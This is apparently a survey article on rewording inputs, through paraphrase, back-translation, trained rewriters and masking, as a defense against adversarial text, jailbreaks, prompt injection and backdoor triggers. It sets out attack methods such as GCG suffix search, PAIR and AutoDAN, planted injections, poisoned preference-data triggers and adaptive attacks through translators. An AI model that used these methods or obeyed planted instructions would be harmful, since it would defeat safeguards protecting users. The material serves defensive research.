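# Paraphrasing inputs as a defense against adversarial text and adversarial prompts

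## How rewording an input is meant to stop an attack

A paraphrase defense rewords each incoming text and passes only the reworded version to the language model or text classifier it protects. The paraphrase is intended to keep what an honest user meant and remove whatever an attacker put in to make the model misbehave. Much of the defense's appeal is that developers can add it without retraining anything, even in front of a model they can reach only over the internet.

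Without the defense, a model f receives an input x and returns f(x). The defense first passes x through a rewriter T, so the system returns f(T(x)). The rewriter may be a translation system, a small model trained for the job or a general chatbot. Many rewriters are random and produce a different paraphrase on each run, so the system can also generate n paraphrases T₁(x), …, Tₙ(x), run f on each, and return the most common answer or the average of the scores. Researchers call this smoothing, and for some kinds of random rewording they can prove that no edit within a stated set changes the answer on a given input.

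### Four kinds of attack

Attacks on text classifiers came first. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) took a line from a movie review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", and changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The classifier then reversed its label, although a person would still read the line as a complaint. An adversarial example is a text changed in this way, so that a classifier gets it wrong but a human reader would keep the original label.

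The program TextFooler makes such edits by swapping synonyms. It ranks the words by how much the classifier's confidence drops when each one is deleted, then works down the list, trying near-synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes. On Yelp reviews, it cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 97.0% to 6.6% while changing about 14% of the words. When human judges labeled a mix of original and edited movie reviews, their labels agreed across the two versions 92% of the time, so a few of the classifier's apparent errors may be reasonable readings of text whose meaning had changed.

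Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, which gave attackers a different target. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is trained not to give away the endings of novels. A customer asks for an ending and adds a string of word fragments, brackets and stray punctuation after the question, and the chatbot answers. The string is called an adversarial suffix, and attackers find it with an automated search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, on the theory that the model will then go on to comply. In each round, it computes gradients to estimate how replacing each token (a word or piece of a word) would change that likelihood. It then tests a batch of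 promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

The customer could also write a readable jailbreak, such as a plain English request that the chatbot play a librarian in a comedy who reads the last chapter aloud. People wrote the early readable jailbreaks by hand. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) automated the work with PAIR, which they describe in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In PAIR, one language model proposes a prompt, the target model replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacking model uses the reply and score to refine the prompt and try again. PAIR often succeeded in fewer than twenty queries, while a GCG run used about 256,000.

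*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic search to find readable jailbreak prompts. It starts with handwritten jailbreaks, has a language model vary them, scores each variant by how likely it makes the target model to open its reply compliantly, and recombines sentences and words from the high scorers. The goal was to evade a simple filter for improbable text, which catches GCG's gibberish but misses fluent prompts.

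In the last kind of attack, called prompt injection, the user is innocent and someone else plants instructions in text that the model reads. For example, a customer might ask a bookshop's chatbot to summarize online reviews, one of which tells any AI system to recommend a certain title over all others. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of injections planted in material that a model retrieves. It found that Microsoft's Bing Chat could follow invisible instructions on the web page a user had open. An attacker can reach an email assistant just by sending it an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user, from a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's designer.

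### Why it might work

Rewording can stop an attack partly because many attacks depend on exact wording. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler choose at random which words to change, while altering the same share of the text, BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews stayed at 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The choice of words therefore matters a great deal, and a rewriter that knows nothing about the attack will probably alter some of them. A GCG suffix seems even more fragile, because the search picks each token for its effect in combination with all the others. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), which first tested the idea on chat models, describes the ideal rewriter as one that preserves natural instructions but fails to reproduce the adversarial tokens accurately enough for them to work.

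Rewriting can also move a text back toward its correct label. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, picture a text as a point on one side of a classifier's decision boundary. Each adversarial edit pushes the point closer to the boundary until it crosses, and they train a rewriter to push it back. A rewriter without this training may still push it part of the way, because fluent rewriting tends to replace an odd phrase such as "engineered circumstances" with a common one, and common phrases appear far more often in f's training data. T does not need to recover the original text, as long as f labels the rewritten text correctly. In work on images, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that cleaning steps rarely restore the original input and mostly smooth the disturbance into something stable.

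The paraphraser's task differs between these two reasons. If an attack depends on its exact wording, almost any rewording should stop it, but to push text back over a boundary, the paraphraser must tend to write text the model handles well. Neither reason suggests that paraphrasing will do much against readable jailbreaks. Those prompts are already fluent, and PAIR's instructions to its attacking model concern role-play, appeals to authority and logical argument, which do not depend on particular words.

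### Three ways it can fail

An attack can survive rewording. The rewriter T is usually a language model too, with weaknesses of its own. Jain and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit them by first finding a suffix that works on f, then finding an input that makes T write out that suffix. An attack may also survive without this planning. A rewriter that changes few words can leave in place the one the attack depends on, and a chatbot used as T sometimes answers the text instead of rewording it.

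An attack can also lie in the meaning of the input, in which case rewording does not remove it. A request to play a librarian who reads the last chapter aloud can be phrased in many ways and remain the same jailbreak. A planted order to recommend a certain book is still an order after a faithful rewording. In these cases a more faithful rewriter is, if anything, a worse defense, and any protection has to come from something other than paraphrase, such as the rewriter refusing the request or leaving part of it out.

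The remaining failure affects ordinary users, when the rewriter changes the meaning of their input. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid in a red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so replacing one noun makes a valid inference uncertain. Some requests don't allow any rewording. A user who wants a paragraph proofread or its words counted needs the model to receive the original text.

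A light rewording may let the attack through, but a heavier one may damage honest inputs. Image defenses face the same tradeoff. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) note in *TARO* that gentle cleaning keeps the detail of a picture but may also keep the adversarial pattern, while strong cleaning removes more of the pattern along with features the classifier needs.

### How researchers measure it

Attack success rate is the percentage of attack attempts that succeed, so a lower rate is better for the defender. Some papers on classifiers instead report adversarial accuracy, which Gupta and colleagues define as 100 minus the attack success rate. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs. For chat models, a score on ordinary instructions takes its place. Evaluating a defense requires both figures, because replacing every input with the same harmless word would stop every attack but also prevent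 the model from doing its task.

A successful attack is easy to count for a classifier, but for a chatbot someone has to decide whether the reply gave the attacker what they asked for, and automated judges differ on this. Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 prompts and replies. The best judge agreed with the humans 88% of the time, while another missed 74% of the jailbreaks. Success rates from papers that use different judges are therefore only loosely comparable.

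How well the defense works depends largely on what the attacker knows. A transfer attack is built against the undefended f and then tried unchanged on the defended system, f(T(x)). Researchers also use "transfer" for attacks that carry over from one model to another. For example, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on small open models and reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An adaptive attack targets the defended system itself. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that such an attack be built after the defense is fully specified and use knowledge of it.

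An attacker's access to the system is separate from their knowledge of the defense. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole system, including its internal parameters, and can compute gradients. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be confidence scores or just the final text. Gray-box access is in between, with key parts hidden, such as the rewriter's parameters. GCG needs white-box access to the model it searches on, TextFooler needs confidence scores, and PAIR needs only replies. An attacker with only black-box access can still be adaptive by querying f(T(x)) and adjusting the attack based on the answers.

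### The precedent from images

Image classifiers had similar defenses years earlier. Athalye and colleagues write them as f(g(x)), where g is a preprocessor that compresses, crops, denoises or rebuilds the picture before the classifier f receives it. Attackers usually find adversarial images by following gradients, but many choices of g leave no usable gradient because the step is random, has jumps, or involves a very long computation. The search then stalls, which makes the defense look strong even though the adversarial images still exist.

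Athalye and colleagues found other ways. Since g(x) is close to x, an attacker can run the image through g as normal and then, when computing the gradient, pretend that g did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The estimated gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. When the preprocessor is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Of nine defenses accepted at a leading 2018 conference, seven seemed strong because they made useful gradients hard to obtain. These methods broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for a set of image transformations whose strongest versions had kept it above 60%. For PixelDefend, which used a generative model to move a suspect image back toward likely ones, accuracy fell to 9% from a claimed 46%.

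Later purifiers did better, though their first reported accuracies also fell under stronger attacks. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators. Its designers reported 71.29% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but *ADBM* (2024) describes a better adaptive attack that reduced this to 45.83%. Wesego and Rooshenas tested a version of DiffPure and two newer purifiers of their own against an attack that makes broad, smooth changes to the picture. The DiffPure version scored 0%, while the newer purifiers scored 85% and 90%. Those two scores come from trials of only 64 images each, and since DiffPure's accuracy fell under later attacks, they still need to be confirmed by other researchers' attacks.

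This record gave reasons to distrust a paraphraser. It works in discrete words, is often random, and runs through a long computation, so a failed gradient search is little evidence that it is robust. There were also reasons to think text might be different. Attacks that treat g as if it did nothing work well against blurring and compression but, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, much less well against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. A paraphraser alters clean inputs too. Jain and colleagues also estimated that attacks like GCG take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, and suggested that preprocessing might hold up better for language models than it had in vision. Methods from the image field may narrow that gap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*,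 list segment-by-segment backpropagation through purifiers among the techniques attackers could adapt to text.

Attackers may not need gradients to break a language model's defenses. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable for text and recommend searching directly over wordings, using reinforcement learning, genetic search or human ingenuity. With a mix of methods, they bypassed twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of these defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

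## Translating reviews into another language and back before classifying them

Translating a text into another language and back is an inexpensive way to reword it. Researchers call this round-trip translation or back-translation. Defenders don't have to train a rewriter, because translation models are free to download, and the final wording comes from the translation model rather than the attacker. If an attacker has inserted an odd near-synonym, translating the text into French and back will often replace it with more usual English.

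Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, tested this with a BERT model that labels reviews as positive or negative. They sampled 1,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 1,000 business reviews from Yelp, and attacked the classifier with six programs from a public library. TextFooler, PWWS and the Kuleshov attack swap in near-synonyms. BAE uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context, DeepWordBug alters single letters, and TextBugger mixes synonyms with misspellings. To test the defense, they translated the adversarial film reviews through Spanish, German and French with the free Opus-MT models, and classified the resulting English.

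One review called a film "Exceptionally well acted by Diane Lane and Richard Gere". TextFooler changed "well" to "opportune", and BERT's label flipped to negative. Translating the altered sentence into another language and back changed its opening to "exceptionally timely performed". The English was still awkward, but BERT classified the sentence as positive again.

More than 66% of the adversarial examples, on average across the six attacks, stopped working after translation into at least one of the three languages and back. TextFooler's examples stopped working most often and BAE's least often, perhaps because BAE already picks words that fit their context, which leaves fewer awkward words for the translator to replace.

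### Choosing a language in advance

A defender can't deploy "at least one of three" languages, because f(T(x)) needs a particular T. The defender has to pick a language before the attack arrives, without knowing which one will work on a given review. Suppose Spanish, German and French each rescue 40 out of 100 attacked reviews, so a defender who picks any one of them gets 40%. The at-least-one score is 40% if all three rescue the same reviews, and 100% if their rescues overlap as little as possible.

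Bhandari and Chen give single-language figures only for TextFooler, as the baseline of a later experiment. About 51% of its examples still fooled BERT after translation into Spanish or French and back, and 52% did after German. Translation stopped TextFooler's examples more often than those of any other attack, so a single language probably stopped fewer than half of the examples from some of the other attacks.

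A defender could run all three translations and take a majority vote. At least two translations would then have to restore the correct label, and the success rate fell as Bhandari and Chen required more languages to agree. The defender could instead raise an alarm whenever any translation changes the label. The 66% would then be a detection rate, but every unaltered review whose label changed in translation would also set off the alarm.

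How often that would happen is unclear, because Bhandari and Chen report no clean accuracy after translation. This omission matters because there are only two labels, so any change to a wrong answer makes it right. If a translator turned every review into gibberish, BERT would have to guess at random. It would still classify half of the adversarial examples correctly in any one language and 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5% of them in at least one of three, which is more than the published 66%, even though the classifier would be useless.

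Opus-MT was not nearly that bad, but it did damage words that the attacker had not touched. In one film review, "the most retiring heart" came back as "the most outgoing heart", and in a Yelp review, "steal IMO" became an "OMI robbery". *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023) studies a different attack but gives a rough idea of how much translation can reduce accuracy on clean text. An English–French round trip lowered a BERT model's accuracy on clean sentences from movie reviews from 95.3% to 86.5%.

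### An attacker with a translator

The 66% comes from a transfer attack, since the six programs knew nothing about the translation step. Bhandari and Chen then took the attacker's side and put the translator inside the search. Their method, NMT-Text-Attack, can be added to any attack that ranks words and then replaces them. It works as follows:

1. Rank the words of the review by their importance to the classifier, as the original attack does.
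2. For each important word, generate up to 40 replacements and put each one into the review.
3. Send every candidate review through the chosen languages and back, and discard those whose translations no longer fool the classifier.
4. Apply the original attack's own checks, such as similarity of meaning, and keep the candidate closest to the original review.

The attacker needs the classifier's outputs and a copy of the translator, but not the classifier's parameters. For the review of Lane and Gere, the search changed "well" to "better" instead of "opportune". After translation into the other language and back, the line read "exceptionally better performed", and BERT still labeled it negative.

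This search returns only examples that survive translation through the chosen languages, so its success rate is how often it finds one. The modified versions of TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS succeeded on 69% to 75% of the film reviews where the original attacks had worked, and on 60% to 71% of the Yelp reviews. Fewer than 34% of the original adversarial examples from film reviews had survived all three round trips, so knowing about the defense helped the attacker a good deal. Allowing more than 40 replacements per word produced even more surviving examples.

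The attacker has to change more words to do this. With the translation check, TextFooler altered 19% of the words in film reviews, up from 16%, and 56% of the words in Yelp reviews, up from 41%. When more than half of the words are different, a person might no longer read the same opinion. Bhandari and Chen address this with automatic similarity scores, but their table repeats the same scores for the modified TextFooler on both datasets, which looks like a copying error. Some of the ordinary examples are doubtful too. In one, PWWS replaced "awful" with "awesome" in a complaint about a haircut, which clearly changes the meaning.

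Could a defender get around all this by keeping the language secret? Bhandari and Chen had TextFooler search with two of the languages and then tested its examples on the third:

| Languages used in the search | Language of the defense | Examples still working | Without the translation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and German | Spanish | 72.9% | 50.6% |
| French and Spanish | German | 74.1% | 52.0% |
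| German and Spanish | French | 67.0% | 50.8% |

Keeping the language secret therefore stopped between a quarter and a third of the adversarial examples, compared with about half if the attacker had not practiced on other languages. This is probably because an edit that survives two translations depends on something translators tend to preserve, so a third translator preserves it too. However, all three languages are Western European, and the same family of models did all the translating. A round trip through Chinese, or with a different kind of translator, might have stopped more of the examples.

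Translators have also improved since then. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) concludes that round trips with frontier models are robust to the classical weaknesses of back-translation. This should reduce the harm to honest inputs, but the effect on attacks is less clear, since a more faithful translator could also preserve more of the attacker's text.

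Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, used GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2024, to back-translate texts for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. On news articles, which the classifier sorts into four topics, back-translation alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack to over 75%. The paper's exact figures are for a vote among back-translation, paraphrasing and summarizing, which raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.3% to 86.3% on the news articles and lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.4%. For BERT on movie reviews, clean accuracy hardly changed. Chance label changes can't explain this recovery, because they would also have made the classifier much less accurate on clean text.

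The prompt asks GPT-4o to translate each sentence into another language and back but to print only the final English, so it may have paraphrased without translating. The larger doubt is that Jiang and colleagues made all their attacks against undefended classifiers. An attacker could put GPT-4o inside the search, as Bhandari and Chen did with Opus-MT, though each candidate would cost more. The 86.3% does not measure how well the defense would work against such an attack.

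### Triggers planted during training

Back-translation is also a natural defense to try against attackers who tamper with training data. Suppose a spammer slips a few hundred emails into the training data for a spam filter. Each is spam, but contains the meaningless token "cf" and is labeled "not spam". The filter learns to let through any message containing "cf", while classifying all other mail normally. The spammer can then get spam past the filter by adding "cf" to it. Researchers call the hidden rule a backdoor and the token its trigger.

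In one way, back-translation can counter this attack more easily than TextFooler's. The attacker must choose the trigger before training and can't search for a new one afterwards, so the translation only has to remove that trigger.

Gupta and Krishna planted rare-word triggers in BERT classifiers for three tasks: judging the sentiment of movie reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting spam. Fewer than 300 poisoned examples gave the attack a 100% success rate. They then translated each test input into French and back. Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, used German on a toxic-comment classifier with a subtler backdoor, which activates only when several trigger words all appear in the same comment.

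| Study | Task | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Krishna | Movie-review sentiment | 95.3% → 86.5% | 100% → 42.0% |
| Gupta and Krishna | Whether one sentence follows from another | 84.3% → 81.4% | 100% → 22.4% |
| Gupta and Krishna | Spam detection | 99.4% → 95.8% | 99.9% → 22.1% |
| Sagar and colleagues | Toxic comments | 82.4% → 79.9% | 99.2% → 43.4% |

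Translation helped in every case, but the trigger still worked between a fifth and two-fifths of the time. Some of these successes are ordinary classification errors. Gupta and Krishna count an attack as successful whenever the classifier gives the attacker's label to an input whose correct label is different, and a classifier that is right 86.5% of the time will sometimes do that without a trigger. However, the 42% success rate on movie reviews is far too high to be explained by ordinary error alone.

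The results improved when Gupta and Krishna also back-translated the training data and trained a new classifier on it. On movie reviews, the attack success rate fell to 35.3% and clean accuracy recovered to 89.9%. On the sentence-pair task, the attack success rate was 11.3% and clean accuracy was 83.1%, close to the accuracy without the defense. Back-translation may have removed some of the triggers before the classifier could learn from them, and the classifier may have adapted to the translator's English. However, this version of the defense requires retraining the model.

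Sagar and colleagues think so many attacks survived round-trip translation because it changed the structure of sentences more than their words. Their sample sentence advises someone to make different choices "to get yourself where you want to be", and translating it into German and back changed only "get" to "find". Their attack works only if every trigger word is present, so losing any one would have stopped it. Since 43% of attacks still succeeded, each trigger word probably survived more than 43% of the time.

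The translation was also slow. It took 142 minutes for 5,000 comments, or about 1.7 seconds each. Replacing random words with dictionary synonyms took 18 seconds for all of them and cut the attack success rate further, to 27%. Sagar and colleagues blame much of the delay on a slow component in their translation software, so the gap would be smaller today, but a round trip still adds two translations to every request.

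### Triggers that mean something

A token such as "cf" has no meaning to translate, so a translator may drop or garble it. An attacker can instead choose a trigger that has meaning. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) planted such triggers in chat models by poisoning a small share of the human preference data that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. When the prompt contains the trigger, the model complies with such requests.

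One trigger was the plain sentence "Now answer this question.", placed before the request. It was translated into French as "Répondez maintenant à cette question" and came back word for word. Going through Spanish only changed the period to a colon. The sentence has a standard equivalent in each language, so any competent translator would preserve it almost unchanged, and better translation therefore helps the attacker here.

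Pathmanathan and colleagues' main method uses a language model to write a different trigger for each prompt, either an added phrase or a rewording. The poisoned model then learns a general pattern rather than a fixed string, so near variants of a trigger also work. When they sampled 100 variants for each of 512 prompts, between 40% and 60% of the variants succeeded. A translator can therefore change several words and still leave a working trigger. By contrast, they expect a round trip to easily break triggers made by swapping in particular synonyms, since translation may well swap those synonyms again.

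They used Google Translate to translate reviews into French, Russian and Spanish and back, and describe both the fixed sentence and the generated triggers as resilient "at some level". That phrase is vague, and they plot the results without stating the numbers. The translated examples make the explanation convincing, but they don't show how much of the attack's success remained.

In the GPT-4o tests by Jiang and colleagues, one trigger was also an ordinary sentence, "I watch this 3D movie", and their three-way vote reduced its success rate from 100% to 13.7% on movie reviews and 2.2% on news articles. This supports the vote but doesn't show that translation alone would have removed the sentence. One of the three votes came from a summarizer, which could easily leave a stray remark about a film out of a news story, and GPT-4o may also have corrected the sentence's odd tense.

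Some triggers contain no fixed words. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure that puts a subordinate clause first. They turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and trained the classifier to react to that order of clauses. Translating a review into another language and back might undo the structure or keep it, depending on the translator and the language. With Jiang and colleagues' vote, the success rate of such a trigger fell from 100% to 3.3% on news articles, but only from 87.4% to 43.7% on movie reviews. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) adds a second trigger, the subjunctive mood, as in "Were he to aspire for both". On movie reviews, the subjunctive alone set off the backdoor 87% to 89% of the time, so restoring the usual order of clauses would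 not be enough to stop this attack.

*Kallima* (2022) uses round-trip translation as the trigger. The attacker translates some of the training texts into Chinese and back, and the classifier learns to associate the resulting traces, such as a shift toward the present tense and tidier prepositions, with the attacker's chosen label. A defender who back-translated every input with a similar translator could add the trigger to clean texts.

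## Training a model to undo adversarial edits

A translator rewords everything, including words the attacker never changed. Gupta and colleagues trained a rewriter, ATINTER, to reverse only the attacker's edits and copy the rest. It starts from the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a general-purpose model that turns one text into another.

The training data come from TextFooler. The attack changes a text one word at a time, x → x̂₁ → … → x̂ₖ, until the label flips. Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler over a whole training set, kept the half-finished versions along with the finished ones, and trained the rewriter T to satisfy two conditions:

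T(x̂ᵢ) = x for every step i, and T(x) = x for unaltered text.

Suppose TextFooler edits the review that calls its characters "totally estranged from reality", first changing "totally" to "fully" and then "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances". T learns to output the original review from each of three inputs: the version with one change, the version with both, and the original itself. The version with one change is included because even a single change pushes the text toward the wrong label.

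A faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning of its input, including any small shift in meaning that an attacker has introduced. ATINTER should instead reverse that shift. It should also leave text that no attacker has edited unchanged, rather than rewording it as a paraphraser would. This limits the harm it can do to ordinary users.

### How much it stopped

Gupta and colleagues defended a BERT classifier on four tasks. SST-2 and MR contain short movie-review excerpts. In AG News, the classifier sorts news articles into four topics, and in MNLI it decides whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other.

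| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Attack success that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% → 92.0% | 4.8% → 24.0% | 76.0% |
| MR | 84.2% → 84.3% | 10.7% → 21.1% | 78.9% |
| AG News | 94.9% → 94.7% | 18.2% → 73.0% | 27.0% |
| MNLI | 83.5% → 83.0% | 1.1% → 16.1% | 83.9% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, as the training was meant to ensure. But TextFooler still fooled the defended classifier on three out of four SST-2 excerpts and about five out of six MNLI pairs. The defense stopped most attacks only on news. Many words in a news article indicate its topic, so T probably needs to restore only a few of them. MNLI inputs are nearly as long, but a single noun can decide the answer.

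The gain on SST-2 was still larger than that of any of the five other defenses in the same test. The best of these, ADFAR, reached 19.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. SAFER, a smoothing defense, reached 8.7%. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) later did better without a rewriter. It removes one component from the classifier's internal representation of each text, which reduced TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 to 66.6%.

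ATINTER was trained only on TextFooler's synonyms, but it also helped against misspellings. It raised SST-2 accuracy under DeepWordBug, which alters letters, from 18.6% to 25.3%. It barely helped against BAE, where SST-2 accuracy rose from 33.9% to 34.2% and no other task gained more than 2.5 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that BAE's edits differ from TextFooler's because a language model picks them. BAE's edits also fit their context, so a rewriter that has learned to copy natural text will tend to copy them too.

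A defender can place the same rewriter in front of other classifiers without retraining it. The version trained on SST-2 raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1%, and two smaller models gained about 15 points each. Its results on other tasks were mixed. Accuracy on MR was 29.3%, higher than with the rewriter trained on MR itself, probably because SST-2 supplied more than six times as many training examples. Accuracy on AG News was 30.8%, far below the 73.0% with the rewriter trained on news, and accuracy on MNLI was only 2.8%.

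Larger rewriters worked much better. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, accuracy rose from 21.9% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters to 45.9% with one of 3 billion, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. The smallest rewriter barely helped, since the undefended classifier averages 20.4% on the same attacks. Even with the largest, the classifier misclassified more than half of the attacked inputs. Accuracy under TextFooler also rose, from 24.0% to 26.5%, when Gupta and colleagues first trained the standard rewriter to repair Wikipedia sentences with 15% of their words swapped at random.

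The standard system took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defense that retrains part of the classifier without adding a second model. A delay of 95 milliseconds is short enough for most uses, though the 3-billion-parameter version would presumably take longer.

### Attacking the rewriter itself

These figures come from a harder test than the translation experiments in which attackers worked only on the undefended classifier. Gupta and colleagues allowed each attack unlimited queries to the whole system f(T(x)), so TextFooler could adjust its edits based on which ones still worked after rewriting. On SST-2 it needed 137 queries per excerpt instead of 95, which matters little to an attacker with no query limit. However, TextFooler was designed to attack a classifier alone, and its search does not target weaknesses in T.

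Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the rewriter, but give two reasons why this would be hard. An attack on a model usually needs that model's output scores, and the attacker sees only the scores of the classifier that follows the rewriter. Attacks on models that write text are also rarer, because a small change to the input tends to force a larger change in the output. They did not test either reason, and they advise anyone who uses the method to do so.

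Lacking T's scores does little to stop an attacker. TextFooler didn't have them either and still succeeded on 76% of SST-2 excerpts. Bhandari and Chen's search through a translator also used the final classifier's outputs. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker even less information. They targeted fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence and then judge a claim in several steps, and the attacker learned only whether the system called the claim true or false. One language model reworded the claim, and another revised the first model's instructions after each verdict. On modern systems, this changed the verdict for 20% to 40% of claims within ten tries each.

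The second reason may even favor the attacker. If small edits cause large, unpredictable changes in T's output, it is hard to make T write one exact sentence. But an attacker who only wants a wrong label can accept almost any of those changes, as long as the input still reads properly to a person.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, built an attack of this kind. They adapted TextFooler to an English–French translator followed by a sentiment classifier, and searched for word swaps that changed the sentiment of the translation. The attacker could read the translations and the classifier's scores but had no access to the translator's parameters. In one case, they replaced "desperate" with "upsetting" in the phrase "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". The French came out as something like "light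 and moving, endless", which the classifier correctly called positive, so the mistake was the translator's.

ATINTER might resist this better than a translator, since it mostly copies and so has fewer chances to go wrong. But copying also gives the attacker an easier route, because any edit that T copies reaches the classifier. BAE produced many such edits even though it wasn't targeting T.

### Masking words and refilling them

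Collecting thousands of attacks for training is laborious, and it ties the rewriter to those attacks. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, instead used BERT, which is already trained to predict missing words. Their method makes ten copies of the input, blanks out random words in each, inserts some extra blanks, and has BERT fill them all in. The system then averages the classifier's scores for the ten refilled copies. The hope is that some blanks will replace the attacker's words and that BERT will fill them with more ordinary ones.

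The results depended heavily on how many synonyms the attacker could choose from. With 12 candidates per word, accuracy on long film reviews under TextFooler rose from 20.4% to 81.5%. With 50 candidates, it rose from 2.8% to 51.0% on the reviews and from 19.4% to only 34.9% on news articles. Li and colleagues argue that long candidate lists damage the meaning of the text, which would make the 50-candidate attack partly unfair. Their example supports this: TextFooler attacked the defended system by turning a sentence about "good common logical sense" into one about "the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless". The refilled copies were still full of such phrases, but the classifier labeled them correctly.

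Most of the benefit came from using several copies. Accuracy under the 12-candidate attack was 10% with no defense, 20% with a single refilled copy and an ordinary classifier, and 72% with multiple copies. Retraining the classifier and the word-filler together, with some adversarial training, raised accuracy with multiple copies to 86%. As Li and colleagues note, the full method therefore can't be added to an existing classifier without retraining it.

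In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) left the classifier unchanged and trained only the model that fills in masked words, using text from the task. They masked 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the input and tried three ways of combining the results, rerunning the attacks against each. With 50 candidate replacements per word, TextFooler reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy on news articles to 16.5%. Averaging the confidence scores across copies raised accuracy under attack to 53.5%. Reporting each label's share of the 11 votes gave 69.3%, and reporting only the winning label, with a confidence of 1, gave 84.0%. Accuracy on unattacked articles was 95.6% with all three methods.

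All three versions reword the text in the same way, so the 30-point gap between the first and the last comes mainly from what the attacker sees. TextFooler uses drops in the classifier's confidence to guide its search, and if the reported confidence is always 1 or 0, most edits appear to do nothing. The search then stalls, as gradient searches did against the old image defenses, although adversarial texts may still exist. Bethany and colleagues list several attacks that need only the final label, and one of those would be a better test of the 84.0% figure. Gietz and Kalita also derive certificates for their method, but these typically cover changes to only one or two words.

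Newer defenses in this line of work may leave the text unchanged. DiffuseDef, which Alotaibi and Ahmed treat as a successor to masking and refilling, adds noise to the classifier's internal representation of a text and then removes it in several steps.

### Asking a chat model to clean the text

A defender can use a general chat model without training examples or masks by describing the task to it. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) gave attacked texts to GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT. Under the 50-candidate TextFooler attack, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 81.3% on news articles and from 2.8% to 73.5% on film reviews.

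Those figures are weak evidence that the defense would work in practice, because the prompt contained the correct label. It told GPT-3.5 that an attack had caused a misclassification, named the wrong label and the right one, and asked for a similar sentence that the classifier would label correctly. A real defender doesn't have the right label, and wouldn't need the classifier if they did. Moraffah and colleagues also tried a prompt without the instruction to fit the correct label, which scored 78%. They conclude that the method works when the label is unknown. A plain request for a paraphrase scored 52.7%.

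The 52.7% figure is the closest to what a simple paraphrase defense would achieve here, but it comes from a transfer test. GPT-3.5 received texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier, and no attacker tried again with the defense in place. The paper reports clean accuracy only for the classifier without rewriting, so it is unknown how much, if at all, rewriting would reduce accuracy for honest users.

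The cleaned texts also show that a topic classifier can choose the right label even when the rewriter hasn't restored the original meaning. One article reported that consumer prices had fallen as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. After the attack and the cleaning, it said prices had fallen "due to a significant increase in energy costs", the opposite explanation, but the classifier still confidently and correctly labeled it as business. In another article, TextFooler had changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and GPT-3.5 left that phrase in place. The classifier again chose the right label, but a chatbot asked to summarize either article would have repeated the errors.

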